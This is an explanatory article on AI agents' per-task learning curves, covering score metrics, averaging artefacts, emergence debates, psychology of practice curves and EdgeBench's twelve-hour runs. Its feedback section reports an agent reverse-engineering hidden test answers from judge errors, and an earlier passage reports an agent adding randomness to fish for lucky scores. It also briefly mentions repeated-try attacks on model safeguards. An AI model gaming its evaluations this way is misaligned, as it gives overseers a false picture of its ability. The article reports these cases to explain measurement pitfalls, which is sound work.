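# Per-task learning curves of AI agents: plateaus, sudden jumps and regressions

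## What a learning curve of an AI agent records

A learning curve plots performance against experience. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. For an agent, experience is usually the time spent on a task or the number of attempts at it, and performance is a score. The curve for a single task tends to be uneven, with scores that stay flat for hours, jump or fall, but the average over many tasks rises smoothly. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in the same 134 tasks.

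The idea of a learning curve comes from psychology, where Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. The English term seems to date from 1903, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021). Machine-learning researchers now use it for two different graphs. Viering and Loog reserve it for performance on new data plotted against the number of training examples, and call a plot of performance against rounds of optimisation a "training curve". An agent's curve on one task is closer to Ebbinghaus's work than to Viering and Loog's learning curve, because the agent practises on the same task it is scored on. A rising curve is therefore, by itself, evidence only about that task.

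### Runs, attempts and scores

The harness is the software around the model. It consists of the tools, the memory, the rules for continuing when the model stops early, and the handling of the context (the text the model receives at each step). A different harness makes a different agent, even with the same model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a "scaffold", another word for harness. The AI company Anthropic uses the term "evaluation harness" differently, for the infrastructure that gives the agent tasks, records its steps and grades the results.

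A run is one continuous period in which an agent works on a task and keeps its files and history. An attempt is one scored try, such as a program the agent submits to hidden tests during a run, or one episode of a game.

The score measures the outcome, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Unfinished work also doesn't raise the score. If an agent spends two hours rewriting a parser that does not yet compile, its curve will stay flat for that time, however well the rewriting is going.

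Take an agent that makes ten attempts at a task worth 100 points:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 20 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Best-so-far score | 20 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The current score is the score of the latest attempt. The best-so-far score is the highest one up to that moment, so it can never fall.

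A plateau is a stretch of attempts or time without a meaningful gain, whether or not a gain comes later. Attempts 1 to 3 form a plateau, and those three scores alone could not have shown whether the agent would improve again. A jump is a large share of a task's total gain that arrives within a short stretch, such as the 35 of 40 points gained at attempt 4. A regression occurs when the current score falls below a level reached earlier. The example has two regressions, at attempt 5 (from 55 to 40) and at attempt 8 (from 60 to 30), but neither appears in the best-so-far row.

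"Meaningful" and "large" are matters of judgement, and a game with many dice rolls needs a higher threshold than a proof checker. Regression to the mean is a separate phenomenon, despite its name. Ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones, so the current score can fall without any loss of skill.

### Learning and repetition

An agent can get better at a task without any change to its model. As it works, its context fills with feedback such as error messages, test results and the scores of earlier attempts, and the model bases its next step on all of it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *EdgeBench* treats it as the learning algorithm in its runs. What the agent learns this way disappears with the context unless it is saved elsewhere.

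Notes and files carry information from one session to the next. In a pattern developers call the Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts the model afresh on the same workspace, and the model reads and updates a progress file before it continues. Anthropic's account of harness design for long-running applications describes a related arrangement in which one agent breaks a product specification into a list of tasks and a second implements them one feature at a time, leaving structured files for the next session. The half-finished product is also a kind of memory, which makes it harder to call a rising score "learning". On a task with forty parts, the score can rise simply because the agent has finished more of them, even if it hasn't become any better at the work.

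The third route is training, which changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The change outlasts any context or workspace and affects every later task, including tasks it makes the model worse at. For this route, the horizontal axis counts training steps, and each point on a problem's curve is the model's success rate on that problem after that many steps.

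A best-so-far curve can rise without any of this. Suppose someone writes the ten scores of the example on slips of paper and draws them from a hat. The first draw averages 42, the better of two 52, the best of three 57 and the best of four 59, while the best of all ten is always 60. The curve rises smoothly with diminishing returns, even though no learning has taken place. Real agents produce the same effect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, on a benchmark of 500 software repairs. It solved 34.4% of them in a single try. With five independent tries and no memory between them, it solved 52.9% at least once.

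An agent can even raise its best-so-far curve by becoming more erratic. *EdgeBench* describes a case from the development of its tasks, in which an agent was writing a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed because it had worked out that more variable play gave it a better chance of a lucky evaluation. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

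Best-so-far scores alone can hardly distinguish learning from luck. A run that scored 20, 20, 20, 55, 20, 20, 60, 20, 20, 20 would have the same best-so-far row as the example, but would most naturally be read as two lucky attempts. Current scores help more. In the example, the last seven attempts average 51, against 20 for the first three, so most of the gain held. If the ten scores were in random order, the three 20s would come first in only 1 of 120 arrangements. This suggests learning but doesn't prove it, since nobody chose that pattern before looking at the scores. The scores also don't show which kind of memory produced the gain, or whether the agent had merely finished more of the job. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the memory, give the agent the same total time in separate fresh starts, and compare the results.

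### What goes on the axes

The choice between plotting the current score and the best-so-far score depends on whether old results are still usable. A programmer can go back to the version that scored 60 and loses only the time spent on attempt 8, which scored 30, but a player cannot replace today's game with last week's. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent's next attempt therefore needs the current scores, which show that two of the last six attempts fell well short of the best. The best-so-far score also assumes that somebody can recognise the best attempt. In a benchmark the grader does that, but a user with ten versions of a report and no grader may well pick the wrong one.

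Many tasks have no partial credit, and then a third quantity is needed, the probability of success. If the pass mark in the example were 50, the record would shrink to five failures and five successes (attempts 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10), and the difference between 20 and 40 would vanish from it. A single pass or fail says very little about a probability, so the estimate has to come from repetition. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues pair it with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. With m attempts on a task, of which c succeed, the estimates are

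pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten independent attempts with five successes give a pass@2 of 0.78 and a pass^2 of 0.22. The condition of independence matters here. The ten attempts of the example belong to one run and share a history, so these formulas do not apply to them, although nothing in the arithmetic would stop anyone from using them. For DeepSWE-preview, pass^5 was 15.5%, which leaves a wide band of tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes did not.

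The horizontal axis can show hours, attempts or tokens. Hours measure how long a user waits, but they include delays from slow servers and outages. In *EdgeBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, which may partly explain why the later part of GPT-5.4's average curve differed from the forecast. Counting attempts removes these delays, but an attempt can represent very different amounts of work, since one agent submits every few minutes and another works for hours before its first submission. Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, come closest to measuring computing effort. A model that reasons at length before each step uses more tokens for the same number of attempts, so its curve extends further to the right.

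Whether a curve appears to have a plateau can depend on whether it is plotted against attempts or hours. Suppose the agent in the example made its first three attempts within half an hour and then worked for three hours before the fourth. The plateau is three points wide and looks like a slow start when plotted against attempts, but it fills the first three and a half hours of the run when plotted against time. To measure progress during such gaps, the *EdgeBench* software also grades a snapshot of the agent's workspace at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the result.

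Many authors plot time on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same width, so the stretch from half an hour to one hour is as wide as the stretch from six hours to twelve. Viering and Loog suggest considering such axes for learning curves in general, because a linear axis may hide small but real gains. However, a logarithmic axis also makes late plateaus look shorter. A plateau over the last six hours of a twelve-hour run takes up half of a linear axis, but only about a fifth of a logarithmic one that starts at half an hour.

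### One run is not a task's curve

An agent's learning curve usually differs between runs of the same task, sometimes greatly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. Judged by the first run alone, Qwen would rank far above Gemini, but the third run would reverse the order. Long runs also vary. On one geophysics task in *EdgeBench*, three twelve-hour runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a mean final score of 41.9 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 47.4, which means that some runs nearly solved the task and others made almost no progress.

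Runs differ partly because a language model picks each token at random from a distribution. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists the behaviour of outside services and the design of the scoring function as causes. Bjarnason and colleagues compared 60,000 records of agent runs and found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Each step becomes input to the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different strategy. Runs still differed when the model was set to always choose the most likely token, because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers varied. Across the 500 tasks, the gap between an agent's best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Averaging over 500 tasks cancels out much of the random variation, so a single task's curve is more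 exposed to it.

Viering and Loog distinguish three learning curves in ordinary machine learning. An individual curve comes from one training set, the expected curve averages over many training sets for the same problem, and the problem-average curve averages over many problems. The distinction carries over fairly well to agents, where the counterparts are the curve of one run, the mean of many runs on one task, and the average curve over many tasks. People who refer to a task's learning curve usually mean the average over many runs, but they often have data from only one run.

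Averaging several runs smooths away the jumps in them. Suppose a second run of the example also starts at 20 and leaps to 55, but at attempt 7 instead of attempt 4. At attempts 4 to 6, the mean of the two best-so-far scores is 37.5, a score neither run ever had. The mean rises in two steps, although each run made a single leap of 35 points. With twenty runs that leap at twenty different attempts, the climb would look gradual. The mean still shows what score to expect after a given number of attempts, but it is misleading about how an agent gets from 20 to 55, so the separate runs need to be shown beside it.

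There are four kinds of evidence about the shapes of these curves. Mathematics and research on human learning show how much an average curve can differ from every individual curve used to calculate it. Records of long runs and repeated play show how often plateaus, jumps and regressions occur. Controlled comparisons change one thing at a time, such as the agent's memory or feedback, and measure the effect on the score. Training studies track performance on individual problems as the model's weights change.

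## How averaging and scoring change the shape of a curve

An average over many tasks can rise steadily even when no single task does, and all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Both effects come from arithmetic, so they can appear in the scores of any learner, whether an AI agent, a student or an animal. Psychologists argued about them for decades before anyone plotted an AI agent's scores, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI agents.

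### Jumps at different times

Suppose an agent works on four tasks for eight hours each. On every task it scores 0 until it finds the solution and 100 from then on. It needs one hour for task A, two for B, four for C and eight for D.

| Hours | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
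| Task D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The averages at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours rise by 25 points with each doubling of time, so they lie on a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. The score on each task didn't change until the agent had the solution, but someone who saw only the bottom row would probably think that the agent was making steady progress.

With four tasks, a plot of the average at every minute would still have four large steps. The steps shrink as the number of tasks grows. In a set of 134 tasks, the size of *EdgeBench*, a jump from 0 to 100 on one task raises the average by three quarters of a point, which is hard to see on most charts.

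The general rule is simple. If there are N tasks, and task i jumps from 0 to 100 at time T_i, then

average at time t = 100 × (number of tasks with T_i ≤ t) / N

If each task's score jumps once, and all the jumps are the same height, the average curve follows the cumulative distribution of the jump times. It is steep when many tasks are jumping and flat when few are, so its slope doesn't measure how fast the agent improves within a task. If the jumps differ in height, each is weighted by its height.

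The shape of the average therefore depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the jump times cluster around a typical value on a logarithmic scale, with a few very early and a few very late, the average is S-shaped on that scale. *EdgeBench* fits an S-shaped curve to its averages, but even a perfect fit would not show whether individual tasks jump or climb gradually. For example, four tasks that each scored 25, 50, 75 and 100 at the four times would have the same averages at those times as the four that jumped.

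A smooth average rules out most of the tasks jumping at the same moment, as they could if the harness gave every run a new tool in the sixth hour or a service outage ended for all of them at once. Smoothness is therefore evidence that any jumps come at different times, but not that there are none.

Averaging also changes the shape of curves that rise more gently than a vertical step. A textbook chapter, *Combining information from multiple participants*, simulates 100 learners who each make no progress for a while and then improve by a nearly constant amount on every trial. One starts improving almost immediately, and another takes 80 trials to start. The average curve looks as if learning began at once. Its slope depends on how many learners are improving at that point, so it bends even though each learner's own curve is nearly straight once improvement starts.

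### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose an agent's score on one task rises from 30 to 70 while its score on another falls from 70 to 30. The average starts and ends at 50, and if both scores change at the same pace, it stays there throughout. A flat average can therefore mean either that neither score changed or that two large changes offset each other.

Best-so-far scores don't reveal the drop. The task that fell keeps its old best of 70 while the other climbs to 70, so the average best-so-far score rises from 50 to 70. This 20-point gain is misleading if the agent can't go back to its earlier work, because its score on one of the two tasks has fallen by more than half.

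Gains and losses on different tasks usually cancel only in part when scores are averaged. If the score rises by 50 points on 30 of 100 tasks, falls by 50 on 10 and stays the same on the other 60, the average gain is 10 points, the same as if every task had gained 10. But someone who relies on the agent for one of the 10 tasks that fell would see a 50-point drop. One extra line in a table, showing how many tasks rose and how many fell, is enough to tell the two cases apart.

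Gains and losses can also cancel within a single task when its score is a sum over many parts. If a program passes 60 of 100 hidden tests, and the next version passes 12 that failed before but fails 12 that used to pass, the score stays at 60. The curve shows a plateau, though 24 of the 100 results have changed. Only the individual test results can distinguish this plateau from one where the agent submitted the same program twice.

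### Repeated attempts without learning

A rising average doesn't require any learning either. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at two tasks, with a fresh start each time. On the easy task each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and on the hard one with probability 0.01. Pass@k is then one minus the probability that all k attempts fail:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 |
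|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Hard task (p = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The average rises slowly, by a little under 0.3 for each tenfold increase in attempts, but neither task follows that pattern. The easy task is almost certain to be solved within ten attempts, and all the remaining gain comes from the hard one. The average reaches 0.53 by the seventh attempt but does not pass 0.80 until the 92nd. On a chart, the agent appears to have learned quickly and then run into difficulty, although its ability never changed.

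When many tasks are averaged instead of two, the curve can follow a regular law. Brown and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt maths and coding problems repeatedly, and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When the success rate is high, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by roughly the same factor.

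Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is odd here, because failures on a single problem should disappear much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.5, every ten further attempts divide it by 1,024. Under a power law with b = 1, going from 10 attempts to 20 halves the failures, but going from 100 to 110 removes only about 9% of them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the Pythia family of language models on 128 maths problems and found that failures declined exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law.

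After k attempts, a model has solved most of the problems whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k, but few of those well below it. How fast the average improves therefore depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems with a rate below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and the share still unsolved after k attempts falls at the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, with independent attempts and under mild mathematical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b for large k if and only if the success rates near zero have that density.

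The calculation is easiest when the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to b = 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). Half the problems remain unsolved after one attempt, a tenth after nine, and a hundredth after 99. If more problems have success rates near zero, b is smaller and the share solved rises more slowly. With b = 0.5, reducing the failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

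In experiments on getting past models' safeguards by repeated tries, most models followed a power law, but the average success rate against Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt had succeeded against this model within the permitted number of tries. This exception supports the theory, because there was no group of nearly hopeless prompts to slow the average down. The two-task example doesn't give a power law in the long run either. Once the agent has solved the easy task, the average failure rate is half of 0.99^k, an ordinary exponential.

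This makes an average hard to extrapolate, because its later course depends on the problems the data tell us least about. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.001, a hundred attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and the results will then look the same as those for an impossible problem. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of all the problems, including the number with no successes, and calculate the future average from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the average.

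This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, p. If an agent learns from its failures during a run, p rises, so the calculation gives only the baseline curve for an agent with no memory.

### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent abilities"

Averaging smooths out jumps in a learning curve, but a scoring rule can create them. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent must get all of them right to pass, and each step succeeds independently with probability q. The agent then passes the task with probability q^10.

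| Success rate per step | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps succeed | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| All ten succeed, with one retry of each failed step | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

As q, the agent's success rate on each step, rises, its success rate on the whole task hardly moves at first and then shoots up. Near q = 0.7, one more percentage point per step adds about 0.4 points to the task success rate, but near q = 0.99 it adds about 9. Giving credit for each step would instead show a gradual rise from 70% to 99%. The flat part looks even flatter in a small test. At q = 0.7, an agent that tries 20 such tasks has a 56% chance of failing all of them and so appearing to lack the ability completely.

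The bottom row is important for agents because they can often try again. If the agent notices when a step has failed and can retry it once, the success rate at q = 0.7 rises from 0.03 to 0.39. An agent that began to check its work halfway through a series of attempts would show a jump of that size without getting better at the steps themselves. The sudden change would be real, but we could not tell from a pass-or-fail record whether the agent had started checking its work or improved at the steps.

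The largest dispute about this effect concerns language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating the smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such abilities. On a typical chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain model size and then rises far above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a handful of examples and specialised coding tasks as emergent abilities. Each point on such a chart is a different model, whereas a learning curve follows one agent over time, but the same scoring arithmetic applies to both.

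A year later, Schaeffer and two colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, metrics such as exact match, which credit only completely correct answers, jump sharply as models grow. For the same models, the probability of individual tokens or the cross-entropy loss follows a smooth, predictable power law.

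The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. If a correct answer has n tokens and the average loss on them is L, the model produces exactly that answer with probability e^(−nL). The four columns of the table correspond to losses of 0.36, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.01 per step, with n = 10. As the loss declines smoothly, the probability of a perfect answer stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The climb comes later and is steeper for longer answers.

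This apparently explains only some of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others in place. Part of the evidence for the remaining jumps comes from training the same kind of model several times from different random starting values, known as seeds. The resulting models can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, and if hardly any models lie in between, changing the metric does not remove the gap. The average over all the models can still rise gradually as more of them land in the group with the ability, by the same arithmetic as for tasks A to D, with models in place of tasks. The survey also points to reorganisations inside the models, in which the way a network computes its answers changes along with its score.

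The two sides were partly answering different questions. For someone who needs all ten steps done, the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 is real and valuable, and it would be strange to call it a mirage. The metric argument concerns the cause of the rise. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The argument also weakens the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, since someone who had measured the success rate per step could have predicted this one. But they would have needed to know in advance which steps the task requires and whether those steps fail independently, which is seldom obvious before anyone has solved the task.

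A jump in an agent's record therefore needs checking against a finer score where one exists, such as the number of hidden tests passed. Some jumps appear in both scores and still have a mundane cause. A program with one missing bracket fails every test, so adding the bracket can raise the score from 0 to 80, even though the agent had done most of the work beforehand.

### Group curves in psychology

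In the 1930s, psychologists disagreed about whether an animal learns to tell two signals apart by gradual trial and error or by testing one hypothesis after another. Researchers can't tell which from a group average, because animals that test hypotheses and hit on the right answer at different times also produce a gradual curve. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky insisted at the time that valid information about behaviour could come "only by studying the actual individual as an individual". Most researchers instead moved to faster experiments on small animals and averaged the results, and learning came to look slow and gradual.

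In *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956), William Estes sorted learning functions by how averaging affects them. Some keep both their form and the meaning of their constants. For example, the average of several straight lines is a straight line whose slope is the average of their slopes. Others keep their form, but their constants are no longer simple to interpret. The average of curves of the form log(cx) has the same form, but its constant is the geometric mean of the individual values of c. For a third group, which includes the exponential curves common in theories of learning, the average has a different form from any of the individual curves.

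Estes still saw a use for group curves in testing hypotheses about individuals. He advised researchers to calculate the average curve that a hypothesis implies and compare it with the observed one. A mismatch counts against the hypothesis, but a match proves little because other hypotheses may imply the same average. For tasks A to D, the averages of 25, 50, 75 and 100 refute the hypothesis that all the tasks jump at the same hour, but not the hypothesis that each task climbs steadily, which is also false.

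The power law of practice is the best-known case of psychologists treating an averaged curve as if it described individual learners. People get faster at a task with practice, and the gains are large early and smaller later. For many years the accepted formula was a power function, in which response time above some minimum is proportional to N^(−β) after N trials. With β = 0.5, this excess time halves whenever the amount of practice quadruples. The main rival was the exponential function, in which the excess halves after every fixed number of trials. The difference matters to theory because an exponential learner removes the same fraction of the remaining excess on every trial, while under a power law that fraction shrinks with practice, as though learning were slowing down.

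Averaging makes exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two people both start 1,000 milliseconds above their fastest possible time. One halves the excess every 10 trials and the other every 100. Their average excess falls by 28% over the first 10 trials, but by only 7% between trials 100 and 110. Each person is still improving at the same relative rate, but the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain by then, so the average follows the slow one, much as the hard task dominated the average of repeated attempts. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) discusses this effect in general terms and builds on an earlier proof that averages of exponential functions tend towards a power function.

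Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested this in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They gathered 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and fitted exponential and power functions to each series instead of to averages. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. When they averaged the data, the comparison shifted in favour of the power function.

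The exponential also turned out to be too simple, because it assumes that gains are largest at the start and shrink from then on. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates a curve for each person while pooling information across people. This reduces the noise in individual data without the distortion of averaging. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks, a delayed exponential fitted better, with improvement that begins slowly, speeds up and then slows down. Such a delay would look like a short plateau at the start of a curve. These studies measured how fast people respond, so they are weak evidence about the form of an agent's scores. But averaging can mislead in the same way for agents. Researchers relied on the wrong formula for years because they had fitted it to averages.

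The case for sudden change is stronger for animals. *The Learning Curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) examined individual records from several standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck at a light, rabbits and rats learning to blink at a signal, and mice learning to find a platform in a pool of water. The familiar gradual curve was a product of group averaging. Individual animals went from the untrained level to the trained level abruptly, often in nearly a single step. Their performance rose at least as steeply as people's detection of a faint signal does when the signal gradually gets stronger. This resemblance led Gallistel and colleagues to suggest that the animal collects evidence and then decides, instead of gradually strengthening a habit.

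To date the change, they used cumulative records, which plot the running total of an animal's responses against the number of trials. The slope of the record is the rate of responding, so a change in the rate appears as a bend. After each trial, their procedure draws a straight line from the start of the record to the latest point and finds the earlier trial where the record is furthest from the line. A statistical test then compares the responses before and after this candidate change point. If the evidence passes a threshold set in advance, the procedure accepts the change and starts again from that trial.

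If an animal responds on none of its first 20 trials and on all of the next 20, its running total after 40 trials is 20, and a straight line from the start to that point has a slope of one half. The gap between the line and the running total is widest at trial 20, where the line is at 10 and the total is 0, so the procedure places the change there. The same method would work on an agent's record of passes and failures or, with a different test, on its current scores. It would be pointless on best-so-far scores, because a single lucky attempt would look like a permanent change.

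The statistical test is essential because every irregular record has a point where it lies furthest from the line. For the same reason, it is risky to line up many curves at their own jumps and average them to recover the shape that ordinary averaging destroys. Random series of passes and failures will also average to a neat step if each is lined up at the place where its success rate rises most. A convincing jump has to be larger than the jumps that the same search finds in random data.

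*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* later found the same pattern in a more natural setting, where mice were free to explore a complex maze with a water port. Their average learning curve looked continuous, but each mouse improved rather quickly, at a different time. At least half of the mice also changed abruptly in how they got to the water. A good number showed no clear switch, so the result is a reason not to assume that learning is gradual, but it doesn't prove that learning always comes in steps.

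### Questions that call for an average

An average is the right measure when the question is about the average. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* gives the example of asking whether a training programme improves reading on average. But an average can mislead people who use it to explain how learning happens, because it may not describe any individual. If half of a café's customers order tea every day and the other half order coffee, the average order is half tea and half coffee, which no customer orders. The owner can still use that average to decide how much of each to buy.

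When a company gives an agent hundreds of varied tasks and values a point equally on each, the company's total result depends on the average score, not on whether the points came from a few large jumps or many small gains. The same is true when comparing two agents, or two harnesses, on the same tasks with the same amount of time. The average can predict results on new tasks only if they come from a similar mix, and the number of tasks limits its precision. When an agent has solved half of 134 pass-or-fail tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

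Decisions about a particular task require that task's own record. Four hours into the example with tasks A to D, the average score is 75, and extrapolating its straight line correctly predicts a gain of 25 points over the next four hours. Running all four tasks for that long would take 16 hours of agent time, although A, B and C are already finished. With the separate curves, the company could run only D and gain the same 25 points in four hours of agent time. But D's scores so far are all zero, so its record does not show that the solution is four hours away.

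## Runs of twelve hours and more on a single task

Most of the detailed evidence about long runs comes from *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's Seed research group published in July 2026. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation (searching a vast number of possible arrangements for a good one), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language. Another is to reconstruct a plume of polluted groundwater from measurements at a few wells. Human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours, and a maximum of 320, on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their times.

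ByteDance looked for tasks that reward repeated work and that no current agent should be able to finish completely. It left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating a graphical interface, because a low score there might reflect poor perception instead of poor learning. Because the tasks were selected to reward repeated work, the results are a weaker guide to jobs that an agent either completes on the first try or can't do at all.

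The five models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GPT models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and the other three ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. In most of its runs, Opus 4.8 could keep up to a million tokens in its context before the harness condensed them, compared with 200,000 to 256,000 for the other models.

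Each agent had three twelve-hour runs on each task, which makes 402 curves per agent and about 24,000 hours for all five agents. The total was roughly 38,000 hours. Longer runs and additional experiments presumably account for most of the difference.

### Feedback and hidden scoring

An agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment with the task materials and some tools for checking its own work. A second container holds the judge and the hidden tests. When the agent submits its work, the judge runs those tests and returns the feedback the task allows, such as a score, a list of failed tests or comments based on a marking scheme. The agent can then revise its work and submit again. If it stops early or crashes, the harness software restarts it. The software also runs hidden checks at fixed intervals, which produce scores in addition to those from submissions.

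Frequent feedback also lets an agent raise its score without doing the task. During the development of *EdgeBench*, one agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge reported its error on each case. The agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from those errors. It then submitted them as a table and scored 1.000, while the best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165. On a chart, such a rise would look like a breakthrough. ByteDance revised or excluded the tasks where it found such tricks and limited the feedback and the number of submissions, but it accepts that these measures can't prevent every trick.

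### Curves on single tasks

ByteDance describes the single-task curves as ranging from smooth gains to long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs and irregular regressions. It published scores at two-hour intervals for 51 of the tasks, and these include clear examples of several of these shapes. Each score in the table is the average, over three runs, of the best score reached so far, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the three final scores.

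| Task and model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h | 12 h | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in analysis, GPT-5.5 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 33.9 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 5.1 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, Opus 4.8 | 31.0 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, GPT-5.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 24.7 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements, GLM-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |
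| OpenTTD, GLM-5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenTTD, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 26.4 |

GPT-5.5 improved steadily at filling in missing proofs in analysis, which a computer program then checks. After the second hour, its mean score rose by between 3.5 and 6.4 points in every two-hour period. The project contains many theorems, so there is often another one the agent can prove.

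On a second proof project, a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, all three Opus 4.8 runs had reached 50.6 by hour six and got no further. A higher score was possible, since GPT-5.5 also averaged 50.6 at hour six and went on to 75.1. The scoring rules may explain the plateau. The main theorems earn no points until the agent has proved every result they depend on, so an agent can make progress for hours without a change in its score. But this doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 would have improved with more time.

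GLM-5.1's mean score was only 2.1 after four hours of searching for the best order of 1,000 elements, but it reached 23.6 after six hours. At least one run must therefore have gained more than 20 points in those two hours. Progress was similarly delayed in the dungeon game NetHack, where the mean was 2.3 at hour four and 21.6 at hour eight. If these runs had been stopped after four hours, the agent would have appeared to be making almost no progress.

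Some curves stay flat throughout, either at zero or at a high score. In OpenTTD, the agent writes a program that runs a transport company, and GLM-5.1's programs scored zero throughout the run. On a task that extends Schemathesis, a tool for testing web services, GLM-5.1 averaged 61.9 after both two and twelve hours, so all of its progress came before the first published score.

Sometimes every model plateaus at the same score. All five scored exactly 15.0 in every run on a task about proving whether certain simple computing machines ever stop. They also all scored 100 on building an engine for processing streams of data, even though ByteDance had aimed for tasks that no agent could finish. The two plateaus look the same apart from their height, but there was still room to improve on the first task, where none of the models could earn the next piece of credit. On the second, they had already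 earned full credit.

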